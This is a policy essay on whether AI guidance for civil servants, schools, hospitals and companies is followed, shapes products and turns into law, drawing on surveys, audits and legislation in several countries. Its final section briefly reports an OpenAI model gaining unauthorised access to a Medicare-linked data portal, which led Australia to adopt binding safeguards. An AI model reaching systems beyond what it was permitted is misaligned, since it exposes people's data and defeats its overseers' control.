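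The draft in the British column is the AI Knowledge Hub's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, from September 2026. It also tells staff not to enter personal information, apparently even into their department's own systems. Read literally, this would stop a benefits officer from using an approved tool to summarise a claimant's letter, which is probably not what the drafters meant.

"Must" became more common in Britain and Australia, but the word doesn't reliably show how binding a rule is. The playbook says, for instance, that civil servants "must ensure that AI systems generate a positive impact on stakeholders". No manager could discipline anyone for breaking that rule. Nobody can check whether officials in Kansas obey the order that they "shall not" assume AI output to be truthful. The 2023 British rule against entering classified information used only "should never", yet an official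 who broke it could have been dismissed or prosecuted under secrecy law.

A better test of which rules hardened is whether someone else could tell that an official or agency had broken them. Anyone can look for an Australian agency's transparency statement or a Canadian department's impact assessment, and auditors have begun to do so. It is much harder to find out whether an official checked a chatbot's summary before sending it to a minister. The rules that hardened most clearly are therefore often about paperwork. The instruction to check the output probably matters more to the public, but following it still depends mainly on each official's conscience and available time.

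### Approved tools and the reasons for change

Governments justified their early rules mainly by citing the risk of leaks. British officials pointed out in 2023 that, beyond data protection law, the government had no oversight of what happened to information typed into a public chatbot. Approved tools reduced that problem. Britain's Cabinet Office began piloting its own tool, Assist, in November 2023, and Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) describes it as the first general-purpose AI tool approved for use across the government. Australia's finance department is developing GovAI Chat, a secure tool for public servants, according to a statement hosted by ANU Cybernetics.

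This is why a stricter data rule could accompany wider use. From October 2025 to February 2026, more than 221,000 British civil servants took part in training that included drafting advice and correspondence, according to Baroness Lloyd's answer. The 2023 ban on writing policy papers applied to public tools, and its stated reason was that the prompt would disclose the policy, which is largely not a concern with a secure tool.

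Later documents give more weight to adoption. The Australian government says it should be "held to a high ethical standard", but its policy is also meant to speed up the use of AI. It cites the pace of technical change as its reason for revising the policy, much as British officials did in 2024. The technology had kept changing in the United States too, but M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 after a change of president, and the new administration presented the old rules as a barrier to innovation.

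In Britain, a minister loosened guidance within days of its publication. In late September 2026, the AI Knowledge Hub advised civil servants to use AI only when they needed it, choose smaller models and keep prompts short to save energy and money. Its advice that they did not need to thank the chatbot attracted some press attention. Koopman (2026) reported in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants* that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the page changed. He said that costs and the environment were important, "but so is encouraging AI adoption".

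The 2024 framework had already given similar advice to the guidance he removed, telling officials to use generative AI only when "relevant, appropriate, and proportionate" and to choose the smallest model that met their needs. Weerts had criticised American and European drafters for largely ignoring the environmental impact of AI. British drafters had included it for more than two years before people noticed and it became a problem for the government. Narayan said officials were reviewing similar pages.

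## Do the people addressed know and follow the guidance?

In a survey that Education Week reported in May 2026, 58% of teachers said they had received no guidance on using AI to grade pupils' work and give feedback, and 69% said they had received none on using it for one-to-one tutoring. Most of those who had guidance had received it informally. By then at least 34 American states had published school AI guidance. Some of the teachers who reported having no guidance may work in places where the published guidance does not mention grading, and others may never have seen the guidance.

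A survey can show whether guidance reached people, or at least whether they remember it. Compliance is harder to measure, because a teacher who pastes pupils' names into a chatbot has little reason to admit it, and probably nobody saw her do it.

### What teachers and pupils report

In the 2024–25 school year, 85% of teachers and 86% of students used AI, according to *CDT Survey Research Finds Use of AI in K-12 Schools* from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington non-profit. Half of the students used it for school. The full report, *Hand in Hand*, describes training and guidance as helpful but lagging behind use, and only about half of teachers had received any training or information on AI from their school.

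RAND, a research organisation that regularly surveys American schools, found much lower use. In spring 2025, 53% of English, maths and science teachers used AI to plan lessons or teach, according to Route Fifty's *State leaders can shape responsible AI use in schools, report finds* (2025). The two figures are compatible because RAND asked a narrower question. The Center for Democracy & Technology also surveyed only middle and high school teachers, according to CSBA's *AI's risks and benefits according to teachers and students*, and leaving out primary teachers probably raised its figure. RAND's figure had risen by more than 25 percentage points in a year, roughly doubling.

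In a RAND survey covering the 2023–24 school year, only 18% of principals said that their school or district had provided any guidance on AI. In RAND's 2025 surveys, about 35% of district leaders said they trained students to use AI, but only 19% of students said their teachers had given them guidance.

People higher up in an organization tend to report more guidance and training than the people below them. Education Week (2025) found that school and district leaders were more likely than teachers to have attended at least one training session on AI. Surveys of administrators will therefore tend to overstate how much guidance and training reaches classrooms.

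In autumn 2023, RAND surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,020 teachers and 231 districts (CSBA, *Teachers slow to embrace AI*). *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools in K–12 Classrooms* (Diliberti, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 60% of districts expected to have trained teachers on AI by the end of that school year. Urban districts were the least likely to do so. Because urban districts tend to be large, the share of teachers trained was probably below 60% even if every district kept to its plan. In interviews, district leaders said they were focusing more on getting teachers to use AI than on writing rules for students.

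These figures do not measure compliance, even when combined. MeriTalk SLG reported a survey in which 85% of teachers had used AI and 46% said it was generally permitted in 2024–25, up from 36% a year earlier. The difference between 85% and 46% does not show that 39% of teachers broke a rule, because many of those teachers probably worked in schools that allowed some uses or had no rule.

### Government offices and hospitals

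The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, surveyed 87 government bodies rather than individuals for *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The survey took place in autumn 2023, a few months after civil servants received their first guidance on ChatGPT. Some bodies said they found the range of guidance difficult to navigate and did not know where to find a definitive view. Only 30% had assurance processes that explicitly covered the risks of AI. Of the 32 bodies that had already deployed AI, fewer than half said they always or usually identified each use at an organisational level before it began, which would make it hard for the rest to apply their rules to every use.

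The survey excluded individuals' own use of public chatbots, so it cannot show how many officials were putting government information into ChatGPT, which the June 2023 advice was mainly meant to prevent.

In health care, NHS England complained in 2025 that doctors were still widely using unapproved AI scribes. This suggests that many were not following its advice, but the complaint doesn't measure how many. A survey could ask doctors which tool they used and whether they knew what NHS England had said about it. Doctors who have never heard of the advice need to be told about it. Repeating it will not help those who know about it and use an unapproved scribe anyway, but an approved one bought by their hospital might.

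### American agencies and their legal duties

Audits avoid some of these problems because the researcher checks what an organisation has done instead of taking its word. The most thorough audit covered rules with more legal force than guidance. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, examined two presidential executive orders and a statute, all from 2019 or 2020, that told federal agencies how to promote and manage AI. They divided these into 45 requirements. In October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, they searched public sources for evidence that agencies had met these requirements.

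The researchers could confirm that agencies had met about 27% of the requirements. Agencies had failed to meet another 16% by the deadline, and the researchers could not determine whether the remaining 58% had been met. Actual compliance may have been higher, since an agency can meet a requirement without publishing that it has done so.

That excuse does not apply when agencies are required to publish something. One of the orders required agencies with regulatory powers to post their plans for regulating AI by May 2021. Eighteen months after the deadline, the researchers found plans from five of the 41 agencies they thought the order covered. One of the five, from the Department of Energy, had "None" in every section.

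The other order required agencies to publish inventories of their own uses of AI, but 168 of 220 agencies (76%) had not published one. Some of them may not have used AI, and the order did not say whether agencies had to report that they had no uses. Even on the count most favourable to the agencies, 47% had published nothing, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

The statute set deadlines for four requirements, and the government missed all of them. One required the White House budget office to issue a guidance memorandum on buying and using AI by October 2021, but the office had not done so when the researchers checked 13 months later.

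Lawrence and colleagues blame agencies' poor compliance on shortages of staff, expertise and leadership, and say vague drafting made it worse. They asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies had to publish plans, and never got an answer. Agencies did better on the executive-order requirements that set a date and named a specific product.

Reporting has since increased. Congress required the inventories by law, and by 2025 they listed more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 agencies, five times as many as in 2023, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Agencies were also using far more AI by then, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from better compliance.

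The 2022 results suggest that people can ignore a legal duty almost as easily as advice if nobody checks on them. Ohio's law on school AI policies may have the same weakness, because it doesn't name anyone to check that districts have a policy.

### Britain's transparency records before and after the duty

Britain made a voluntary document mandatory while keeping its purpose the same, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's form for describing its algorithms, was voluntary from 2021, and the public register held fewer than ten records in 2022, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026). The government made the form mandatory for central departments in February 2024. It phased in the requirement from that March, according to *Making the Algorithmic Transparency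 Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Government Digital Service, 2025).

The voluntary period also shows why auditors should not rely on what organisations say about themselves. Of the 32 bodies in the National Audit Office's survey that had deployed AI, eight said they were "always or usually compliant with the standard", Computer Weekly reported, when the whole register held seven records. Some of the eight may have had no tools that needed a record, and others may have overstated their compliance.

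Records were still scarce almost a year after the announcement. In its March 2025 report *Use of AI in Government*, the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, criticised the slow progress and asked for an update on departments' compliance within six months. By the end of that year, departments had published a record for every relevant tool they had identified as of March, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. This excluded the many public bodies that work at arm's length from departments. The later totals in the table come from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, and from Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, a private collection of the records.

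| Date | Records in the register | Source |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 7 | Computer Weekly |
| January 2025 | 33 | Public Accounts Committee |
| May 2025 | 59 | Government Digital Service |
| April 2026 | 125 | *Designing transparency for government AI* |
| August 2026 | 136 | Tesseract Academy |

More than two years of voluntary use produced seven records, and about two and a half years of compulsory use added 129. The duty very likely contributed to this increase, but departments were also adopting more AI, and the duty came with a central team that helped them fill in the form.

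During the compulsory period, the register gained 26 records in the ten months to January 2025 and another 26 in the next four. The law had not changed, but by then MPs were asking about the numbers and the government had merged two teams working on the standard. The phased start probably also explains part of the delay.

Nobody can say what proportion of the relevant tools the 136 records cover. The government admits, in an answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*, that no single mandatory system counts all the AI tools in operation. The total is also a poor guide to the most sensitive tools, because it includes entries such as the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer. No regulator reviews the records, and Pi and colleagues found no penalty for leaving a tool out. Each organisation decides when a tool has changed enough to need an updated record.

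In China, companies offering AI services to the public must file details with the regulator before launch, and some app stores refuse new apps that lack a registration number. By November 2025, China's register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations. The comparison with Britain is unfair in some ways, because China's register covers companies in a much larger country, and some Chinese cities pay firms to register. But Chinese companies cannot launch these services without registering, which gives them a reason to comply that British departments don't have. Even so, Pi and colleagues doubt whether Chinese officials can verify all the technical detail they receive.

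### Australia's missing statements

Australian agencies complied better than the American ones had, although they too faced no penalty. Six months after the February 2025 deadline, Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026) searched for the agencies' mandatory statements on their use of AI and found 110, as reported in *AI Transparency in Practice*. They found none for another 30 public bodies that the policy may have covered.

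The Digital Transformation Agency, which runs the policy, regarded 92 agencies as bound by it and compliant. It had told agencies to email it a link whenever they published a statement. This modest check may help to explain the better result, though writing a short statement is also much easier than listing every use of AI.

The quality of the statements was more disappointing. In 19, the agency mostly repeated or paraphrased the government's instructions and said nothing substantial about its own AI. Fourteen did not mention human oversight, including seven from agencies that were using AI. In five cases, the researchers could not tell whether the agency used AI. These agencies had met the deadline, but a citizen would have learned very little from their statements about whether software had influenced her benefit claim.

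### Does having a policy improve practice?

If a survey found that teachers in schools with an AI policy were more careful with pupils' data than teachers elsewhere, the policy might be the reason, but so might other differences between the schools. In RAND's survey of principals, 25% of those in the richest schools reported having guidance, compared with 13% in the poorest. Richer schools can also afford more technical staff, better software and more training, any of which could make teachers more careful.

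An invented example shows how large this effect could be. It has 1,000 schools from each group, and teachers handle data well in 60% of the rich schools and 30% of the poor ones, whether or not the school has guidance.

| | Schools with guidance | Schools without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rich schools | 250, of which 150 handle data well | 750, of which 450 handle data well |
| Poor schools | 130, of which 39 handle data well | 870, of which 261 handle data well |
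| Share that handle data well | 189 of 380, or 50% | 711 of 1,620, or 44% |

Schools with guidance are six percentage points ahead even though the guidance had no effect. On these assumptions, wealth could not produce a 30-point gap, so a gap that large would need another cause. That cause might still not be the guidance, because a principal who cares about privacy may both write a policy and watch her staff more closely.

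Problems with AI can also lead schools to write guidance. The Center for Democracy & Technology found that the more a school used AI, the more likely students were to face problems such as data breaches and troubling conversations with chatbots, K-12 Dive reported. If schools tend to write policies after such problems occur, those with policies will have worse records, and readers could wrongly conclude that the policies caused the problems.

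Comparing the same schools before and after they receive guidance removes some of these differences, but not the effect of time. Between 2023 and 2025, teachers gained experience with chatbots and the products changed, so teachers' habits would have changed even without guidance. Britain's transparency register has the same problem, because there was no similar group of departments for which the standard stayed voluntary.

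None of the surveys and audits described here was an experiment. A state could run one cheaply by sending its guidance, with a short training session, to a random half of its districts in September and to the rest in January. Any difference between the two halves in December would probably be due to the guidance and training. To separate the effects of the guidance and the training, the state would need a third group that received only the guidance.

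Choosing what to measure would be harder. Teachers who have just attended a training session know what they are supposed to say in a questionnaire. Network records could show whether they had switched from public chatbots to approved ones on school computers, but not what they did on their own phones.

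## Does guidance shape products and industry practice?

Teachers can follow guidance they have never read if companies build it into their software. For example, if a company sets its chatbot to reject pupils' names, every school that buys the product will handle names more carefully, even without training its staff.

A feature like this becomes an *industry norm* when most suppliers adopt it and buyers expect it, whether or not the law requires it. Public documents can lead to norms when buyers make them a condition of purchase, when an outside body certifies organisations that follow them, or when companies publicly promise to follow them.

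Marchant wrote for the Carnegie Council that about two-thirds of the AI soft law programmes in his inventory with Gutierrez had no public mechanism for ensuring delivery. The more effective programmes tended to have credible indirect enforcement and to seem legitimate. He gives the example of stem cell research, where the top journals publish only scientists who can show that they follow agreed standards. Scientists need to publish, so they have a reason to follow the standards even though no official can fine them for ignoring them.

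### Purchasing

Governments buy a lot of software, so they can put their own advice into contracts. Few of the early soft-law programmes discussed this. In The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent*, Gutierrez reports that he searched the inventory for the word "procurement" and found it in only 44 programmes. Of the 86 statements he compiled on procurement, 72% addressed people within the issuing body's own sphere of influence, for example by telling a government's agencies how to buy AI. The White House budget office has since gone further by ordering federal agencies to include terms on truthfulness and neutrality in their contracts for language models.

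England's Department for Education has less control over purchases, because schools choose their own software. The department's product safety standards work as purchasing conditions only if schools ask about them. Oak National Academy, a public body that provides lesson materials, presents the standards as questions schools should ask before approving a tool. It also promotes its own AI lesson planner, Aila, as exceeding them.

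Other suppliers quickly claimed compliance. Two weeks after the department published its expectations, Teachmate (2025), which sells AI tools to teachers, announced that it met all those for teacher-facing products. The company had reviewed the text while the department was developing it, and its chief executive had joined ministers to support it. When the department added four standards in January 2026, Teachmate announced that it met those too. In a table in *Purple Mash AI*, 2Simple rates its own product as "Aligned" on filtering, monitoring and security.

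These announcements suggest that suppliers expect schools to care about the standards, but they are poor evidence that any product changed. Two weeks is a short time to redesign a chatbot, so Teachmate may have already met most of the expectations, or adjusted its product while the department was still writing them. A department that consults suppliers may also write standards that describe what those suppliers already do.

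It is hard to find a clear example of a supplier that changed a feature because of the English standards. The best place to look would be the rules on hints and genuine attempts, because they have little legal backing and pupils may dislike them. If a company made its tutoring chatbot withhold answers in England in early 2026 but not in the United States, the standards would be the most likely cause.

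The AI scribes that doctors use provide better evidence of buyers' power. The November 2025 search found only nine scribes that claimed Class I status. Two months later, NHS England opened a registry that required this status, and it listed 19 suppliers at launch. The two counts used different methods, and a company can register a device without improving it. Still, suppliers seem to have cared more about joining the registry than about following the earlier advice.

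### Certifying hospitals

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit that inspects and accredits American hospitals, many of which use its accreditation to qualify for Medicare payments. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of nearly 3,000 health systems, companies and patient organisations (CHAI, 2025). Neither is a public body, but they drew on public documents, including an AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

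Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* has seven elements, including governance, staff training and confidential reporting of safety incidents. Its advice on buying AI is the most likely to affect products. Under this advice, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested its tool, how it checked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that represents the hospital's own patients. The hospital should also consider contract terms that forbid the vendor to re-identify patients from anonymised data, allow the hospital to audit the vendor, and penalise breaches. If many hospitals ask the same questions, vendors may well run tests they would otherwise have skipped.

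The two organisations had promised more detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification. They released both in June 2026, a week apart, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The certification covers how an organisation manages AI and does not validate individual products, as MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* (2026) explains. A certified hospital could therefore be using an unsafe tool, though it should have a process for detecting the problem.

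Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), New Jersey's largest health network, announced a month after the launch that it was the first to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, describes the inspection in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026). The assessor picked an AI tool from the network's inventory, asked for everything connected with it, including the vendor's contract and the data the network had used to evaluate it, and then asked staff whether and how they used it. The inspection is much more demanding than a supplier's table about itself.

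However, the network probably changed little to pass. Klein said AI had been part of the network's identity "long before the Joint Commission launched this new program". Hughes (2026), in *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*, also reports that it had been refining its AI governance for years. A hospital that failed, renegotiated a vendor's contract and then passed would be better evidence that certification affects practice.

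The certificate is still far from the norm. CHAI had said that the Joint Commission would open it to more than 22,000 organisations. URAC, a competing accreditor, awarded its first health care AI accreditations in August 2026, to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*). Competition may make certification cheaper, but an accreditor that depends on applicants also has a reason not to be too strict.

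### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report the models' limitations and protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a model. The government created no system to monitor whether the companies kept these promises.

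In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, they split the commitment on model weights into cybersecurity practices, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

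OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The average was 53%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% for this average, but the scores they report for individual companies fit the lower figure.)

A company could score zero without breaking its promise, because the companies had agreed to publish information under only one of the eight commitments and have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Other scores are probably too generous. All 16 companies earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a government-run consortium, whether or not they shared anything there. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies with no models that generate audio or images got full marks. The average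 among the eight companies that had such models was 84%.

The scores describe what companies had disclosed almost two years ago, and they cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof and that companies report their progress, for example after six months.

### Microsoft's agreement with a teachers' union

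In September 2026 Microsoft made promises that its customers can enforce. It made them in a contract with the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training body led by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union with about 1.8 million members. The AFT said the deal followed "months of intense negotiations". By contrast, Microsoft's August 2025 agreement with California on AI in education expressly created no enforceable rights (California Governor's Office, 2025).

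The table lists some of the main terms of the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026).

| Subject | What Microsoft agreed | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Training AI models | It will not use students' or educators' data. | It may use the data to improve safety and security tools. It may also use de-identified technical data to improve products, but not to train generative models. |
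| Products covered | Generative AI that it designs and markets mainly for education | General-purpose office, search and workplace products are excluded. |
| Companion chatbots | It will not offer features that simulate friendship or foster emotional dependency. | None stated |
| Outside checks | It will hold or pursue independent security and privacy certificates. | It does not expect its certificate for AI management until the end of 2027. |
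| Duration | Two years, renewable | It can leave with 60 days' notice, but the bans on training with data and selling it are permanent. |

A school district cannot enforce these terms until it has added them to its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, offers every American district the option to add them without renegotiation from 1 November 2026. If a district accepts and Microsoft then trains a model on essays by the district's pupils, the district can seek damages, and it can end the contract if Microsoft does not fix the breach.

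The academy can expel Microsoft from the standard and announce that publicly, but it must first allow a reasonable time for repairs, and it cannot expel the company just because diligent repairs are unfinished. In urgent cases, it can ask a court for an immediate order. The academy might be reluctant to use these powers because it came out of a five-year, $23 million partnership between the union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Sparks, 2026, *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*). Districts are more independent, though a small one may hesitate to sue Microsoft.

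The definition of an educational product could matter more than the penalties, because teachers also use ordinary office software and the agreement excludes general-purpose products, even if schools license them. A district that steers its staff towards Copilot, as Columbus does, would need to ask which Copilot features the standard covers. Sparks also warns that AI can often identify people in supposedly anonymous data by combining details from several sources. The studies behind this warning did not use student data, but the risk applies to the technical data that Microsoft may still use.

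In September, Microsoft was the only company to sign. The union was still negotiating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its president, Randi Weingarten, said she wanted the terms to become "an industry standard". Microsoft's acceptance may make the terms harder for its competitors to refuse, though one large supplier's agreement does not establish a norm.

The agreement owes little to government guidance. The union had published its own principles for technology in schools in 2024, and it justified the agreement by citing the absence of "any meaningful federal and state rules". The agreement still shows that a soft guidance document can lead to enforceable duties without legislation, if its author can bargain with the company.

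### Would companies have acted anyway?

Privacy law, fear of lawsuits and customers' demands could explain most of these changes. If so, compliance should be highest where companies already face legal or market pressure, and lowest where the guidance is their only reason to act.

The White House scores mostly fit this pattern. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. None met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI, which brings in little money. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already suited the commitments better. Model weights seem to be an exception, because scores were low even though companies have strong commercial reasons to protect them. Those low scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect.

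In England, the effect of guidance is hard to isolate because guidance overlaps with existing law. A company that filters out harmful content, for example, may be following the Online Safety Act rather than the guidance; the Department for Education cited the Act in its 2025 expectations.

Pressure from customers is a more likely reason than principle for Microsoft's decision to let districts enforce the new privacy terms. The company describes its commitments as principles it has "long championed", which may explain why it accepted the terms, but its agreement with California a year earlier had ruled out enforcement. Microsoft was negotiating while parents and teachers were campaigning against AI in schools, and it signed five days after New York City announced its moratorium. It could have lost access to classrooms, so it had good reason to offer schools enforceable terms.

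Guidance may still have helped by giving buyers questions to ask. A head teacher with no technical staff can ask whether a tutoring chatbot makes pupils attempt a problem before it shows the answer, because the department has already identified that question. This would influence suppliers only if schools rejected products that failed, and there is little evidence yet that they do. England's proposed certification scheme could provide some evidence, because assessors would examine products that their makers already describe as compliant.

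## When does guidance lead to binding law?

In September 2024 the Australian government published a voluntary AI safety standard, along with a proposal to make most of it compulsory for high-risk AI. Fifteen months later it dropped the proposal. In November 2026 it responded to an AI model's break-in at a government health portal by announcing binding rules, but for a different set of companies.

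Australia had guidance first and will probably have a law later, yet the law may owe little to the guidance. A guidance document and a law can be connected in at least five ways:

- *Copying*: legislators take words or rules from the guidance and enact them.
- *Safe harbour*: a law protects people who follow a named guidance document or standard.
- *Guidance mandate*: a law orders somebody to write guidance or a policy.
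- *Substitution*: a government relies on guidance instead of passing a law.
- *Override*: a law from another source, such as a higher level of government, displaces the guidance.

Only copying makes the content of guidance binding. A safe harbour leaves it voluntary but gives people a legal reason to follow it.

### The OECD's definition of AI

In 2019 the OECD's member governments adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI that defined "AI system". When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, it used a different definition, which covered software made with any technique on an attached list. The list included some ordinary statistical methods, and critics complained that the act would cover far too much software.

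The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. A month later, EU negotiators settled the main terms of the EU AI Act, and the final text, adopted in 2024, follows the OECD's new definition almost word for word. According to the act's preamble, the definition should be "closely aligned" with the work of international organisations. This is a strong case of copying, because legislators changed their text to match a non-binding one and explained why in writing. The EU negotiations may also have influenced the OECD's definition, since many EU governments belong to the OECD and were negotiating the act while it made the revision.

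The wording now has legal consequences. The definition requires an AI system to "infer" how to produce its output, so a program that ranks job applicants by rules a person wrote may fall outside the act. A program that learned to rank them from past hiring decisions falls within it.

### A federal framework in two state laws

In January 2023, the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI risk framework that the Joint Commission drew on. It published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Both documents are voluntary, but two states then wrote them into law.

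Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate against people in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. A company using AI for such decisions needed a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the latest NIST framework, the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, a company could also have defended itself in court if it had found and fixed a violation, for example through an internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's.

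None of this took effect. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, and on 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, drafted by a working group and adopted "nearly verbatim" by the legislature (the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*). Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both acts, told CBS News (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he was maybe "a little bit ahead" of his time.

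The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, replaces a law that relied on existing guidance. It drops the duty of care, the risk-management programmes and the defence, and doesn't mention NIST. Instead, companies must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. The state's attorney general must write detailed rules on these duties. The rules may include "sector-specific guidance or illustrative examples", so the new law may lead to more guidance.

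Texas kept its safe harbour. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code in force since January 2026, forbids several uses of AI, including deliberate unlawful discrimination. Each violation that a company cannot cure carries a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000. If a letting company's internal review finds that a manager set its software to reject applicants of one religion, the company escapes liability under this chapter provided it substantially complies with the newest version of NIST's generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. Following the supplement therefore lowers *q*, the chance of losing, in the formula based on Parrillo's work.

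The incentive is weaker than it looks because most of the prohibitions on companies cover only intentional conduct. A company that makes an honest mistake already faces little risk under the chapter, so it has less reason to pay to comply with a framework.

Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's generative AI supplement, which also lets a federal agency change part of that law without a vote by the state legislature. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework. A similar edit to the supplement would change what a company in Texas has to do to qualify for protection.

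### Laws that ask for more guidance

Japan issued AI guidance for years before it passed an AI statute. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published governance guidelines in 2021, and a combined set for businesses followed in April 2024. In May 2025 parliament passed an act to promote AI research and use. The act requires companies to cooperate with the government's AI policies but contains no fines for those that don't. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and advise the companies involved. It must also prepare guidelines that reflect international norms, which gives guidance a statutory basis without making it binding.

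South Korea went further. The government published ethics standards for AI in December 2020, and four years later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. The act requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI and to label its output. Companies that provide "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and lending, must also manage its risks and arrange human oversight. These duties are binding, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act also lets the government issue new ethics principles, and the science ministry has written guidelines explaining what companies must do.

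The EU combined a mandate with something close to a safe harbour. Its AI Act led to a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes the code as voluntary guidance that companies can use to demonstrate compliance with their binding duties. Signatories promise, for instance, to keep documentation on a model for ten years after its release and to respond within 14 days to requests from firms that build on it. Meta, which refused to sign in 2025, must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

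In all three places, guidance continued after binding law was in place. A legislature that regulates a fast-changing technology in general terms needs somebody to fill in the detail, and guidance is a quick way to do it.

### Canada's code outlives its bill

Canada's government introduced an AI bill in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In September 2023, while the bill was still in committee, the government published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI. The code covers subjects including safety, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The government presented it as a temporary measure until the law took effect.

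The bill died in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The code remained in place without the binding rules it was supposed to precede.

Companies signed the code as a temporary measure. Some may have done so to prepare for the bill, and if so, they lost much of their reason to comply when the bill died.

### Australia drops its guardrails

Australia's case is more complicated because the government wrote the voluntary and mandatory versions together. The voluntary standard had ten "guardrails", such as testing systems, keeping records and providing for human control. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Australian Government, 2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, nine of which were essentially the same. The paper also set out a definition of high-risk AI and several ways to make the guardrails law, according to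 the Australian Department of Industry. The Australian Minister for Industry (2024) said in a release that the voluntary standard would give businesses certainty "ahead of implementing mandatory guardrails".

In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the voluntary standard with new guidance on adopting AI (MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan*). On 2 December the government published a national AI plan that abandoned the mandatory guardrails. The government would rely on existing laws and focus on attracting investment in data centres, according to Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025). Law scholars Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this a "major reversal".

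The Australian Department of Industry's *Keep Australians safe*, a section of the government's AI plan, says that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with the risks of AI. *Australia's official plan for AI safety*, from ADM+S, a research centre on automated decisions, argues in response that the gaps in those laws have been known since 2023 and remain. The Australian Government (2026) nevertheless repeated the sentence about established laws in an April response to a Senate inquiry.

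Two months later an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government commissioned a review in September, and on 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that a new regulator will enforce safety and security standards for companies developing the most advanced models. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, describes the measures as a response to the June incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) adds that hacking incidents involving several AI companies had caused unease worldwide.

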